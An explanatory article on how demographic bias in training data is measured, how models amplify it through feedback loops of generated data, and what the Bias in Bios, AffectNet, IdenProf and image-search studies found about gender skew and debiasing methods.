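# How biased model outputs return to AI training data, and how demographic bias in datasets is measured

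## What demographic bias in a dataset is, and how a model can enlarge it

Demographic bias in a dataset is a systematic difference in how often, or in what roles, groups such as women and men appear in the data. It matters because models learn associations from examples, and many of those examples now come from other models. People post AI-generated text, images and labels, which developers later collect as training data. Some researchers find that this makes the bias grow with each round of training, others find no consistent growth, and still others want to use generated data to correct the bias.

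A training dataset is the set of examples a model learns from. In many datasets, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "surgeon" for a biography, "cooking" for a photograph or "angry" for a face. A demographic attribute is a property of the person in the example, such as gender, race or age. Large datasets rarely record these attributes, so researchers usually infer them from a pronoun, a name or a face. Nobody has checked the inferred gender with the person, and most studies allow only two values for it.

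### Three things called bias

*Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three problems that are all called bias. Representational bias means that a dataset has too few members of a group, stereotypical bias means that it ties a group to certain roles, and model bias means that a model works worse for one group than for another.

One example is AffectNet, a collection of face photographs from internet searches, each labeled with an emotion. Its training portion has nearly equal numbers of female and male faces by inferred gender (142,931 and 139,922). But women make up only 28% of the angry faces (6,962 women and 17,803 men) and 60% of the happy ones. Someone who checked only the totals would miss this stereotype. The totals do reveal an imbalance by race, since 68% of the faces are in the White category.

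Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested how strongly representational and stereotypical bias in a dataset carry over to a model. They made balanced subsets of AffectNet, introduced controlled amounts of each bias, and trained an image classifier on every version, keeping the dataset size and the mix of emotions constant. Stereotypical bias carried over into the predictions more strongly than representational bias, but they caution that the available measures of model bias may be less sensitive to representational bias.

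Both kinds appear in web-scale data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled some 200 million people in a public set of 400 million image-caption pairs. About 42% of the people were men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Men also appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. Across thousands of social categories, the gender skew in the data predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion, two widely used image models trained on this dataset or similar ones. This is good evidence that the models are skewed in the same direction as their data, but it doesn't show by how much, because the fit would be just as good if a model doubled every skew.

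### Baselines

A gender skew is a departure from some proportion, and somebody has to choose the proportion. Three baselines are in common use:

- *Equal shares* means 50% women where the data has two genders.
- *Workforce statistics* means the share of women among people who actually do the job, usually in the United States.
- *The original data* means the share in the dataset from which a model learned, or from which someone built a new dataset.

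About 29% of US janitors and building cleaners are women, according to the official figures in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators. Suppose that women appeared in 20% of the janitor pictures used to train a generator, and that they appear in 29 of the 100 pictures in a dataset of janitors it generated.

| Baseline | Share of women it sets | Share in the dataset | Gender skew |
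|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 29% | 21 points too few women |
| US workforce | 29% | 29% | none |
| Original data (imagined) | 20% | 29% | 9 points too many women |

The pictures are the same in every row.

The share of women in an occupation depends on how the occupation is defined, so workforce statistics are not a neutral benchmark. The image study tested "cleaner" as one job and compared the outputs with a figure of 46% women. That figure is a weighted average of janitors, at 29%, and maids and housekeeping cleaners, at about 89%. Measured against it, the imaginary janitor dataset would be 17 percentage points short of women. When a dataset doesn't name an occupation, equal shares and workforce statistics give nearly the same benchmark, because women held 47% of US jobs in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation,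 class of worker, full- or part-time status*.

### Measures of a model's errors

Shares describe a dataset or a set of outputs. To find out whether a classifier works worse for one group, researchers compare its errors across groups. Suppose a classifier picks out surgeons from biographies, and its test set includes 100 female and 100 male surgeons. If it recognises 60 of the women and 75 of the men, its true positive rates are 60% and 75%, and the *true positive rate gap* is 15 percentage points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named the condition where this gap is zero "equal opportunity".

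The classifier can also wrongly label people as surgeons. Suppose it does this for 5 of the women and 10 of the men who are not surgeons, a false positive gap of 5 points. *Common fairness metrics*, in the documentation of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, defines the *equalised odds difference* as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, here 15 points. The *demographic parity difference* compares how often the classifier answers "surgeon" in each group, whether or not the answer is correct. Here it does so for 65 of the 200 women (32.5%) and 85 of the 200 men (42.5%), a difference of 10 points. With more than two groups, the demographic parity difference is the highest rate minus the lowest.

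These measures can give very different results. If the false positives were instead 20 women and 5 men, the classifier would pick 40% of each group, and the demographic parity difference would fall to zero. The true positive rates would still differ by 15 points, and now the false positive rates would too. The classifier would identify no more female surgeons than before, because the additional women it picked would not be surgeons. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for this reason. They also pointed out that when the groups contain different proportions of surgeons, a classifier that never makes a mistake fails the parity test.

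However, error rates are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. If past discrimination shaped those labels, equal error rates may be little evidence of fairness. Fairlearn therefore suggests demographic parity for data with known biases, but warns that people often misapply it.

Studies of many occupations need a single number to summarize the gaps between men and women. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) subtracts the women's true positive rate from the men's in each of 28 professions, then averages the squared differences. Squaring prevents a gap against men in one profession from cancelling a gap against women in another, and it gives larger gaps more weight.

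### Bias amplification

Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs show a stronger skew than its training data. The best-known case is in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which used imSitu, a dataset of photographs labelled with a verb for the activity and nouns for the roles in it, including the agent who performs it. The agent was a woman in 67% of the training images for cooking and a man in 33%. The researchers trained a model to score the verb and nouns jointly. When they ran it on images it had not seen, it labelled the agent a woman in 84% of the cooking images.

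The bias score for an activity and a gender is the number of images showing that gender doing the activity, divided by the number showing women or men doing it. Amplification is the score in the model's output minus the score in the training data, for the gender that made up more than half in training. For cooking, where that gender was women, amplification was 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. Cooking was far from typical. Mean amplification over all 212 activities was 0.050, and only 46% of activities showed any. Activities that were already more than 70% one gender had a mean of 0.072, so larger skews tended to grow more.

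A model can enlarge a bias in its data by always choosing the most likely answer. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a dataset of female healthcare workers in which nurses are twice as common as doctors. When nothing in an image shows whether the woman is a nurse or a doctor, "nurse" is the most accurate guess. The model therefore labels every woman in these ambiguous images a nurse, even though about a third are doctors.

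*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) tested when models amplify bias, using an artificial image task with adjustable bias. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and its strength varied with the amount of training data and the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence. Image generators can also amplify bias through guidance, a step that pushes a picture harder towards the prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3 and found that guidance strengthened the bias towards the real-world majority gender in 75.0% of male-majority cases and 70.8% of female-majority ones.

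The 2017 measure has weaknesses that affect how any amplification figure should be interpreted. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) re-examined COCO, the second dataset in the 2017 study, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its oven images, so the measure counts ovens as skewed towards men. But with so many men in the dataset, 56% is lower than chance would produce, which means ovens are actually associated with women. When the model exaggerated that association, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

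They also found that the model predicted "man" in 75.6% of images, while men were present in 71.2%. Moving the decision threshold to remove that excess cut measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, so much of the COCO effect came from one adjustable setting in the gender predictor. This does not explain the imSitu result, which comes from a different dataset, but it is a reason to check where the extra skew arose whenever amplification is measured.

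The comparison is harder for image generators because training captions differ from the prompts people type. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) initially measured an average amplification of 12.57% for occupations in Stable Diffusion. But the training captions and test prompts presented the occupations differently, so the whole figure could not be attributed to the model.

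The word "amplification" is used in two senses, which causes confusion. In the strict sense, a model amplifies bias when its outputs are more skewed than its training data. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that this definition doesn't assume parity, so a model that faithfully copies a lopsided dataset amplifies nothing. Several recent studies instead use the word for outputs that are more skewed than the workforce, a comparison that is also informative. Women are 48% of US scientists, but the image models in *Newer Is Not Fairer* showed women in only 1–18% of their pictures of scientists. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), language models asked to invent workers in 41 occupations produced too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones, compared with the actual workforce.

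Not every model enlarges a skew. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the image generator Gen-4 exaggerated the skew in US labour data by about 44%, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduced it. None of these results show whether a model enlarged the skew in its training data or copied a dataset that was already more skewed than the workforce.

### The feedback loop and model collapse

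A feedback loop forms when a model's outputs enter the data used to train its successors. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photo tags. A model learns from tagged photographs on the internet, some users let it tag their new pictures, and the developer later collects those pictures and their tags and trains again. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) emphasises that the earlier model's mistakes are then treated as ground truth. Each round of this cycle is called a generation. If every generation adds some amplification, a skew of 67% can become 84% and keep rising. When Taori and Hashimoto ran such a loop on imSitu, the female share in female-majority activities rose to nearly 100%. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a broader process, in which biased decisions on hiring or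 prison sentences alter people's lives and the altered lives become data. Generated data returns to training more directly, because the output itself becomes the training example.

The same loop, in which models train repeatedly on model output, can also cause model collapse, where models lose rare cases and then quality. Unusual phrasings and uncommon faces disappear first, and in extreme cases all outputs become nearly the same. Model collapse and growing bias can each occur without the other. The share of women in a collection of cooking pictures can rise from 67% to 84% while the pictures stay sharp and varied, and a model can lose rare vocabulary while its gender shares stay the same.

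Proskurina and colleagues found that growing bias and model collapse did not always occur together in a small language model they trained repeatedly on biographies it had generated. When the model continued human-written openings, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely changed after one round (from 42.1 to 42.0), while the averaged gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 15.8. When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, its MMLU score fell to 24.6 after five rounds, roughly what guessing achieves with four options. The gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round but had returned close to its starting value, at 13.5, by the fifth. Developers who test only for collapse could therefore miss growing bias, and a steady bias score doesn't show that the model still works.

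The two failures do occur together when a group is rare in the data, because losing the rare cases means losing the group. Wyllie and colleagues ran a loop on a dataset of celebrity faces. Earlier models supplied both the images and the labels, and the minority group vanished from the data.

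## Gender in a dataset of online biographies

Proskurina and colleagues started their training loop with biographies from a dataset built to study hiring software. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected nearly 400,000 short professional biographies from the web for this dataset and, in *Bias in Bios*, tested whether a classifier recognises the occupations of women and men equally well. Recruiters often read people's websites to learn their occupations, and software can do this for far more people. If the software doesn't recognise that a woman is a surgeon, she may never hear about an opening for a surgeon.

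### Building the dataset

The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched sixteen of its crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name (two capitalised words) followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. They kept the 28 most common occupations, merged variants such as "economics professor" into "professor", and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies, with a median length of 72 words and punctuation marks.

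Each biography's occupation label comes from its opening sentence, and the classifier gets only the text after it. In the paper's invented example, "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" yields the label "nurse". The classifier has to predict that label from later sentences about her degree and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient education.

The researchers inferred gender from the pronouns "she" or "he" in each biography. People usually write their own professional biographies, in the third person, so the researchers consider the pronoun a likely sign of how the person identifies. That makes it better evidence than a name or a face, although they could not confirm who wrote each biography.

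In LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a widely used copy of the dataset with 396,189 biographies, 53.9% of the people are men, but individual occupations are much more skewed. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) gives counts for each occupation, and *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) gives official 2023 US workforce figures for some of them.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women in the dataset | Share of women in the US workforce, 2023 |
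|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 92.7% | 86.3% |
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 45.1% | – |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,271 | 9.7% | – |

The total is close to even because occupations with mostly women, such as nursing, largely offset those with mostly men, such as surgery. For dietitians, nurses and surgeons, the biographies are 4 to 6 percentage points more skewed than the workforce. The two sets of figures cover different years and populations, so differences this small may not mean much, but the dataset is clearly not a representative sample of workers.

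### Gaps between women and men

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested three ways of turning a biography into numbers:

- A *bag of words* records which words occur and ignores their order.
- *Word embeddings* represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. The biography becomes the average of its words.
- A *recurrent neural network* processes the words in sequence and learns how much weight to give each one.

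They trained each classifier twice, once on the full text after the opening sentence and once on that text with the person's first name and eleven gender words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", removed. They call this removal scrubbing. For each occupation, they then subtracted the men's true positive rate from the women's and compared this gap with the share of women in the occupation.

| Text representation | Correlation with names and gender words | Correlation after scrubbing |
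|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the gap rises in a straight line with the share of women. These correlations are high, so the classifiers tended to miss women in mostly male occupations and men in mostly female ones. Scrubbing made the gaps smaller and barely changed overall accuracy, but some occupations still had large gaps, and the pattern across occupations remained. The correlation doesn't show how large the gaps are, because small gaps can correlate with the share of women as strongly as large ones.

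The researchers also tested whether changing only the gendered words could change a prediction. They removed first names from the test biographies, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and ran the classifiers again. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of people using the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% using the word-embedding classifier and 4.6% using the neural network.

The bag-of-words classifier labelled some women correctly only when their biographies used male words. It had originally labelled 14.7% of the rappers in this group as models. It had labelled 4.8% of the surgeons in the group as professors and 3.8% as physicians. Some male paralegals were recognised only when their biographies used female words, and the classifier had originally labelled 7.1% of them as attorneys.

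### Words that stand in for gender

Scrubbing cannot remove all the information about gender, because other words are also correlated with gender. To measure how much remained, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. They used equal numbers of women and men from each occupation, so that the classifiers could not infer gender from occupation. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

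When predicting gender, the network gave the most weight to the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Such words are *proxies*, which carry information about an attribute even after the attribute itself is removed. In every occupation, the occupation network gave more weight to "women" when trained on scrubbed text than when trained on full text. Deleting the proxies as well would be impractical because too many ordinary words correlate with gender.

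The researchers compare this to orchestra auditions. Some orchestras have candidates play behind a curtain, but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender, so the orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

Scrubbing only the training data can backfire. When the network trained on scrubbed text received biographies containing "she", it gave that word much more weight than the network that had seen it in training did. The researchers attribute this to word embeddings, which carry information about words missing from the training biographies. Developers who scrub the training data therefore need to scrub incoming biographies too.

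Proxies may not explain all of the remaining gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that women and men may describe themselves differently, or specialise in different parts of the same occupation. If female surgeons more often worked in fields that share vocabulary with general medicine, a classifier would miss more of them even without using gender. They also found that the network gave weight to "women" in occupations with little or no gap, so using gender information doesn't always produce unequal results. These explanations are hard to separate because the dataset has no labels for specialisms.

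### How a classifier compounds an imbalance

The main argument of *Bias in Bios* is that a classifier with these gaps would make existing imbalances worse. Let *p* be the share of women in an occupation, *W* the true positive rate for women and *M* the rate for men. Of everyone in the occupation, the classifier correctly identifies a fraction *p* × *W* who are women and (1 − *p*) × *M* who are men. The ratio of women to men among the people it identifies is therefore:

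(*p* × *W*) / ((1 − *p*) × *M*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*W* / *M*)

The first factor on the right is the ratio of women to men in the occupation. If *W* is lower than *M*, the second factor is below 1, and women make up a smaller share of the people the classifier identifies than of the occupation. If women are already a minority in the occupation, the classifier *compounds* the imbalance.

In the paper's example, women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. When the biographies included names and gender words, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. Among 10,000 surgeons in the same proportions, it would recognise 796 of the 1,460 women and 6,063 of the 8,540 men, so women would be 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised.

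Any group with a lower true positive rate makes up a smaller share of the people correctly classified in an occupation than of the people who work in it, whether or not the group is a minority. This is a problem across the labour market because, in the test results, the gender already underrepresented in an occupation usually had the lower rate. Men's share among nurses, for example, would shrink in the same way.

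De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this to *compounding injustice*, an idea from political philosophy. It holds that people have a duty not to cause harm through actions that build on an earlier injustice and make it worse. The argument therefore applies only to occupations where past discrimination caused the imbalance.

They also simulated what would happen if people encountered such classifiers repeatedly. In each round, only people the classifier had correctly identified stayed in the candidate pool. They calculated each round's gap from the current share of women, using a straight line fitted to the neural network's results. Over ten rounds, the underrepresented gender's share kept shrinking. If the surgeon classifier's two rates instead stayed the same, women would fall from 14.6% of the pool to about 4% after five rounds.

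This simulation is an early version of the feedback loop, but its data changes because people lose opportunities, not because a model writes new biographies. It assumes that nobody new enters the occupation and that everyone the classifier misses leaves for good. It also ignores false positives, although a recruiter would also see people wrongly labelled as surgeons. The simulation is good evidence that small gaps can add up, but it cannot predict how quickly a real profession would change.

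### Attempts to close the gap

Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, tested more directly whether skew causes errors or only correlates with them, by changing the training data while keeping the test data fixed. As they balanced the original mix, an ordinary classifier's gender gaps shrank. When they went further and turned minorities into majorities, fairness got substantially worse again. They changed the sizes of the occupations at the same time, so gender balance may not account for the whole effect. They also compared eight methods of reducing bias on several datasets and found that none was best under all conditions.

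One simple method gives underrepresented people more weight in training. Eshuijs and colleagues weighted each biography by 1 / (2 × the share of that gender in the occupation). For nurses, this gives each man a weight of about 5.5 and each woman about 0.55, so both genders have the same total influence. They tested the method on a classifier that used BERT, a 2018 language model. The typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) fell from 16.4 to 7.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.1%. When they also gave every occupation equal influence, the gap fell to 6.1 points, but accuracy dropped to 72.1%.

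Other researchers try to remove gender from the numbers that represent a text. *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction in the data that the classifier relied on, and repeats both steps on what remains until linear classifiers can no longer recover gender. A more complex classifier may still recover it.

Newer methods aim to block those classifiers too. They include Obliviator, from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), and the method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026). *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compared the two on representations from a DeepSeek language model. Its own method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 57%, close to the roughly 54% achieved by always answering "man", so very little gender information remained. A classifier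 could still identify the right profession 76% of the time, compared with roughly 50–70% with Obliviator.

Hiding gender doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Eshuijs and colleagues cite earlier research that found no meaningful correlation between how well a method removes gender information and how fair the resulting predictions are.

Equal true positive rates can also hide differences among women. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng and Mackey, 2021), which shares two authors with the original dataset, examined a correction that eliminated the gap between men's and women's rates by setting a different decision threshold for each gender. But a new threshold doesn't change which women score highest, and in mostly male occupations these tended to be the women whose biographies read most like men's.

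To measure this, the researchers scored how feminine each woman's biography was and calculated how strongly that score correlated with her being recognized as a member of her occupation. They then correlated the result with the share of women in each occupation. With word embeddings, this second correlation was 0.85, the same as before the correction. With BERT it was lower, at 0.46, and it disappeared when they scored femininity using only words unrelated to the occupation. The evidence for the problem is therefore good for the older representations but much weaker for BERT.

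### Other languages

In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020), Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues used the same procedure to collect 82,863 biographies in Spanish, 59,490 in French and 12,976 in German. Men made up about 73%, 71% and 78% of the people in these sets, a larger share than in the English set. The researchers measured the average difference in accuracy between women and men in the same occupation. After scrubbing, it was 7.3 percentage points in English and 6.6 in Spanish. With a multilingual version of BERT, the difference ranged from 4.2 points in Spanish to 8.8 in French across the four languages. The languages can't be ranked by these results because the Spanish set covers 72 occupations and the others 27 or 28.

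The web doesn't have enough biographies in many languages. *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2021) found too few in the Indian languages it studied, so it used Google Translate to translate those in the English dataset. The translations can test a classifier in those languages, but they still describe the same people and include none of the biographies that speakers of those languages write about themselves.

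### Tests on recent language models

Language models can name an occupation from a biography without training on the dataset. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) used this to isolate the effect of a first name. They took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men from each occupation, with names and pronouns removed, and inserted 470 first names into each biography. They then asked four open models of up to about 8 billion parameters for the person's occupation.

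In occupations where the models showed a bias, they were more accurate when the name matched the majority gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between how feminine a name is and the true positive rate was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors. One dietitian's biography mentioned pregnancy and becoming a new mother, yet the model predicted "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota. It predicted "dietitian" when the name was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie. Only the name changed, so differences in specialism or writing style cannot explain these results.

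An overall average can obscure large gender gaps within occupations. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that a Llama-3.1 model correctly identified the occupations of 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men, with an overall true positive rate gap of 6.05 points. The typical gap within an occupation, calculated as in the reweighting study, was 28.5 points. This test used a reduced version of the dataset, and bias scores can be unstable on small samples.

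*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open models on 30,000 biographies and compared the occupations the models predicted for women and for men. The gap is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change for both groups to have the same mix of occupations. It was 13.3% for SmolLM2-1.7B and 28.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

A smaller gap can simply mean more wrong answers. SmolLM2 had a smaller gap than Qwen, but it was right for only 28.7% of people, compared with 47.1% for Qwen. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 23%, based on the counts that Han and colleagues published, because women and men in the dataset have different occupations. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) narrows the comparison to women and men in the same sector, which removes some of these differences, but neither measure accounts for whether a prediction is correct.

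### Limits of the dataset

*Bias in Bios* uses only two gender labels, which De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge erases people who don't fit either category. Cheng and Mackey later collected a small set of biographies with nonbinary pronouns, but the standard dataset cannot show how often a classifier gets these people's occupations wrong. It also has no labels for race or class, so it cannot show whether Black women, for example, face larger gaps than white women.

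The people in the dataset are also unusual, since most workers don't have a professional biography online. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset differs from the workforce but think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems reasonable for their main result, that classifiers trained on these biographies have gaps that follow the skew in the data. It is less reasonable to assume that the gaps would be the same size for cleaners or warehouse workers, or for CVs.

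Each person has one occupation label, taken from one sentence, but a surgeon is also a physician and may be a professor. Some predictions counted as errors therefore describe the person accurately. Results for the smallest groups are also imprecise. The dataset has 136 female rappers, and a quarter of the biographies are set aside for testing, so the true positive rate for women in that occupation depends on about 34 people. Changing a single prediction moves it by about 3 percentage points.

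The biographies date from 2014 to 2018, before chatbots made biographies easy to generate. They are therefore a good human-written starting point for experiments with generated data, but they can't show how people, or the AI tools they now use, describe women and men at work today. Their age also complicates tests on recent language models, because many were trained on Common Crawl and their training data may include the original pages, with the opening sentence that gives the answer.

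## Gender in image collections of people at work

The biographies in *Bias in Bios* describe people who say they work in a given occupation, but a picture of a surgeon on the web may show a hired model in a white coat. Developers often collect such pictures through search engines, so audits of image search results also indicate what a dataset built from those results will contain.

### Image search results

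*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the gender balance in Google's pictures of workers with that of the US workforce. In July 2013 the researchers downloaded the top 100 image results for each of 96 job titles. Three online workers labelled the gender of the people in each image, and the researchers kept the majority label. They then dropped occupations whose pictures were hard to interpret. For example, many firefighters were dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers marked as male anyway, and pictures of hairdressers also showed the clients. The remaining 45 occupations had a spread of gender shares close to that of all 535 occupations in the official statistics.

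Women appeared less often than their share of the workforce would predict. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, the researchers estimated that about 45% of the images would show women (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). The results also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes, so that a mostly male job looked even more male. The evidence for exaggeration is weaker, since the test narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Both effects lower the share of women shown in mostly male jobs, but they roughly cancel in mostly female jobs, where the share of women in the images was close to their share of the workforce.

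Counting the women in a set of pictures doesn't measure how the pictures portray them. Many images of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly didn't do the job, but each still counted as a woman in construction. Across occupations, raters thought people of the occupation's majority gender looked slightly more professional. This could reflect the pictures or the raters' own stereotypes.

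Kay and colleagues also asked people to choose a picture of a worker for a business presentation from sets of eight with a manipulated gender mix. Participants favoured the job's majority gender, even after the researchers accounted for how professional or attractive the people in the pictures looked. If people choose the same way when they illustrate web pages, they add to the skew in the next collection of web images.

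The pictures had a small effect on beliefs. Participants estimated the share of women in various jobs, then two weeks later saw a manipulated set of results and estimated again. The pictures determined about 7% of the new estimate. Someone who saw only women would therefore give an estimate about 7 percentage points higher than someone with the same earlier belief who saw only men.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, repeated the comparison with more jobs in *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Wojcik and colleagues, 2018), which analysed over 10,000 Google images for 105 jobs. Men were 60% of the people shown, compared with 54% of the people employed in those jobs in 2017. Women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce in 57% of the jobs and above it in 42%. For example, women were 10% of the chief executives in the images but 28% of actual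 chief executives. In the ten jobs with the largest shortfalls, the gap averaged 33 percentage points.

The two totals, 60% and 54%, are not quite comparable because each job contributed up to 100 images regardless of how many people do it, while the workforce total gives larger occupations more weight. The job-by-job comparisons avoid this problem.

The Pew results don't fit the idea that image search exaggerates stereotypes. In 38% of the jobs, at least 80% of the workers were of one gender, but only 21% of the searches returned results that lopsided. Women were 9% of the plumbers in the pictures and 2% of actual plumbers.

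Some of this variation may come from differences in method. Lam and colleagues assigned gender with a face classifier, which was right for 88% of a sample of the search images. If it misclassified 7% of the male plumbers as women, a set of pictures that matched the workforce exactly would be measured as 9% women. Lam and colleagues also counted every person in a picture, including customers, whereas Kay and colleagues left out images that showed both women and men.

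Both audits cover only jobs that photographs show clearly. Of the 239 job titles on Pew's initial list, only 106 produced search results that mostly showed the relevant worker. Searches for "physical therapist", for example, mostly showed patients. Lam and colleagues had already removed titles that people search for less often than "childcare worker", so uncommon and technical jobs are missing too.

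Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, worked on a much larger scale. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, including occupations and roles such as "neighbour". Three people labelled the gender of each face, and all three agreed for 91% of the images. The researchers matched 685 occupations to the 2019 labour statistics. These occupations averaged 57.5% men in the images and 54% in the workforce (0.15 and 0.08 on the paper's scale from −1, all women, to 1, all men).

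For the same occupations, text from Google News leaned towards neither gender. One likely reason is that a photograph of a doctor usually shows the doctor's gender, which a sentence can leave out. But the text score is hard to compare with a count of faces, because it measures how closely a job title is associated with words such as "she" and "he", and because the researchers rescaled it so that the most female and most male categories are its two ends. They report that other ways of rescaling gave similar results.

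### IdenProf, a dataset built from search results

The developer Moses Olafenwa released the *IdenProf* dataset in 2018 to train classifiers to recognise professionals by how they dress. It contains 11,000 pictures of chefs, doctors, engineers, farmers, firefighters, judges, mechanics, pilots, police officers and waiters, with 900 training images and 200 test images for each profession. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 104 copies by other developers, and researchers still test new models on the dataset.

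Olafenwa published the images with a datasheet, a document in which the maker of a dataset explains how they collected it and what it contains. *D3G* (Hickmon, 2025) reports Olafenwa's figures for IdenProf, in which 80.6% of the people are male and 19.4% are female. By race, 91.1% are White and 8.9% belong to another group. The pictures came from Google Image search, and the skew in its results passed into this training dataset. Olafenwa noted that the search offered more pictures of men than of women, and more of White and Asian people than of Black people.

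Women make up 19.4% of the people in the dataset, about 31 percentage points below an equal share. As with AffectNet, the totals could also hide a stereotype. If women were 19.4% of every profession, a classifier could not use gender to predict a person's job. But the total would be the same if women were half of the doctors, chefs and waiters and about 6% of everyone else, and in that case gender would help predict the job.

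A classifier meant to identify people's jobs from their clothes can also use their apparent gender. Training adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels, and a label such as "pilot" doesn't specify which part of the picture to use. The picture shows hair, face and build as well as the uniform, and anything that helps predict the label can influence the answer.

*Biased Attention* (2023) describes an experiment that isolates this problem. The researchers collected Google images of chief executives, engineers, nurses and school teachers and made two training sets of 3,600 images each. One had equal numbers of women and men in every job. In the other, 90% of the chief executives and engineers were men, and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women.

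A classifier that used only gender, labeling every woman "nurse" and every man "engineer", would be right on 45% of pictures with the 90% skew, compared with 25% for random guessing. It would be right on only 25% of the test images in *Biased Attention*, which had equal numbers of women and men in every job. IdenProf's test images come from the same source as its training images and probably share the skew, in which case using gender would raise a classifier's test score.

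The classifier that Olafenwa released with the dataset identified 79% of the 2,000 test images correctly. This figure doesn't show whether it works equally well for women and men. If 19.4% of the test images show women, as in the whole dataset, there are 388 images of women and 1,612 of men. The classifier could be right for 79% of each group, or for 84% of the men and 58% of the women. It could also misclassify every image of a woman and still reach 79%, if it classified 98% of the images of men correctly.

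Newer models make fewer errors, which limits how large such a gap can be. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested 22 open models that answer questions about images. The seven model families averaged between 86% and 93% on IdenProf, and Hickmon measured 95% for CLIP. At 95%, about 75% of the women would be recognised even if every error fell on a woman. Accuracy still varied by occupation when Hickmon supplemented CLIP with generated pictures of people from different groups. The model recognised every police officer but only 84% of the waiters.

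Clothing can also distort measurements of gender bias. If a model associates suits with competence, and more men than women in the test pictures wear suits, its answers will look biased by gender. For its bias tests, *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* therefore removed pictures in which another model could recognise a job. A classifier trained on IdenProf needs a different check that uses pictures of women and men in the same uniforms and reports a separate true positive rate for each gender in every profession.

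### Age and gender in online images

An image collection can have the right number of women and still misrepresent their ages. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared the apparent ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. They reused the Google images from the 2024 study, in which labellers had also assigned each face to one of seven age bands. Women were on average about a third of a band younger than men. The bands differ in width, so this doesn't translate into a fixed number of years.

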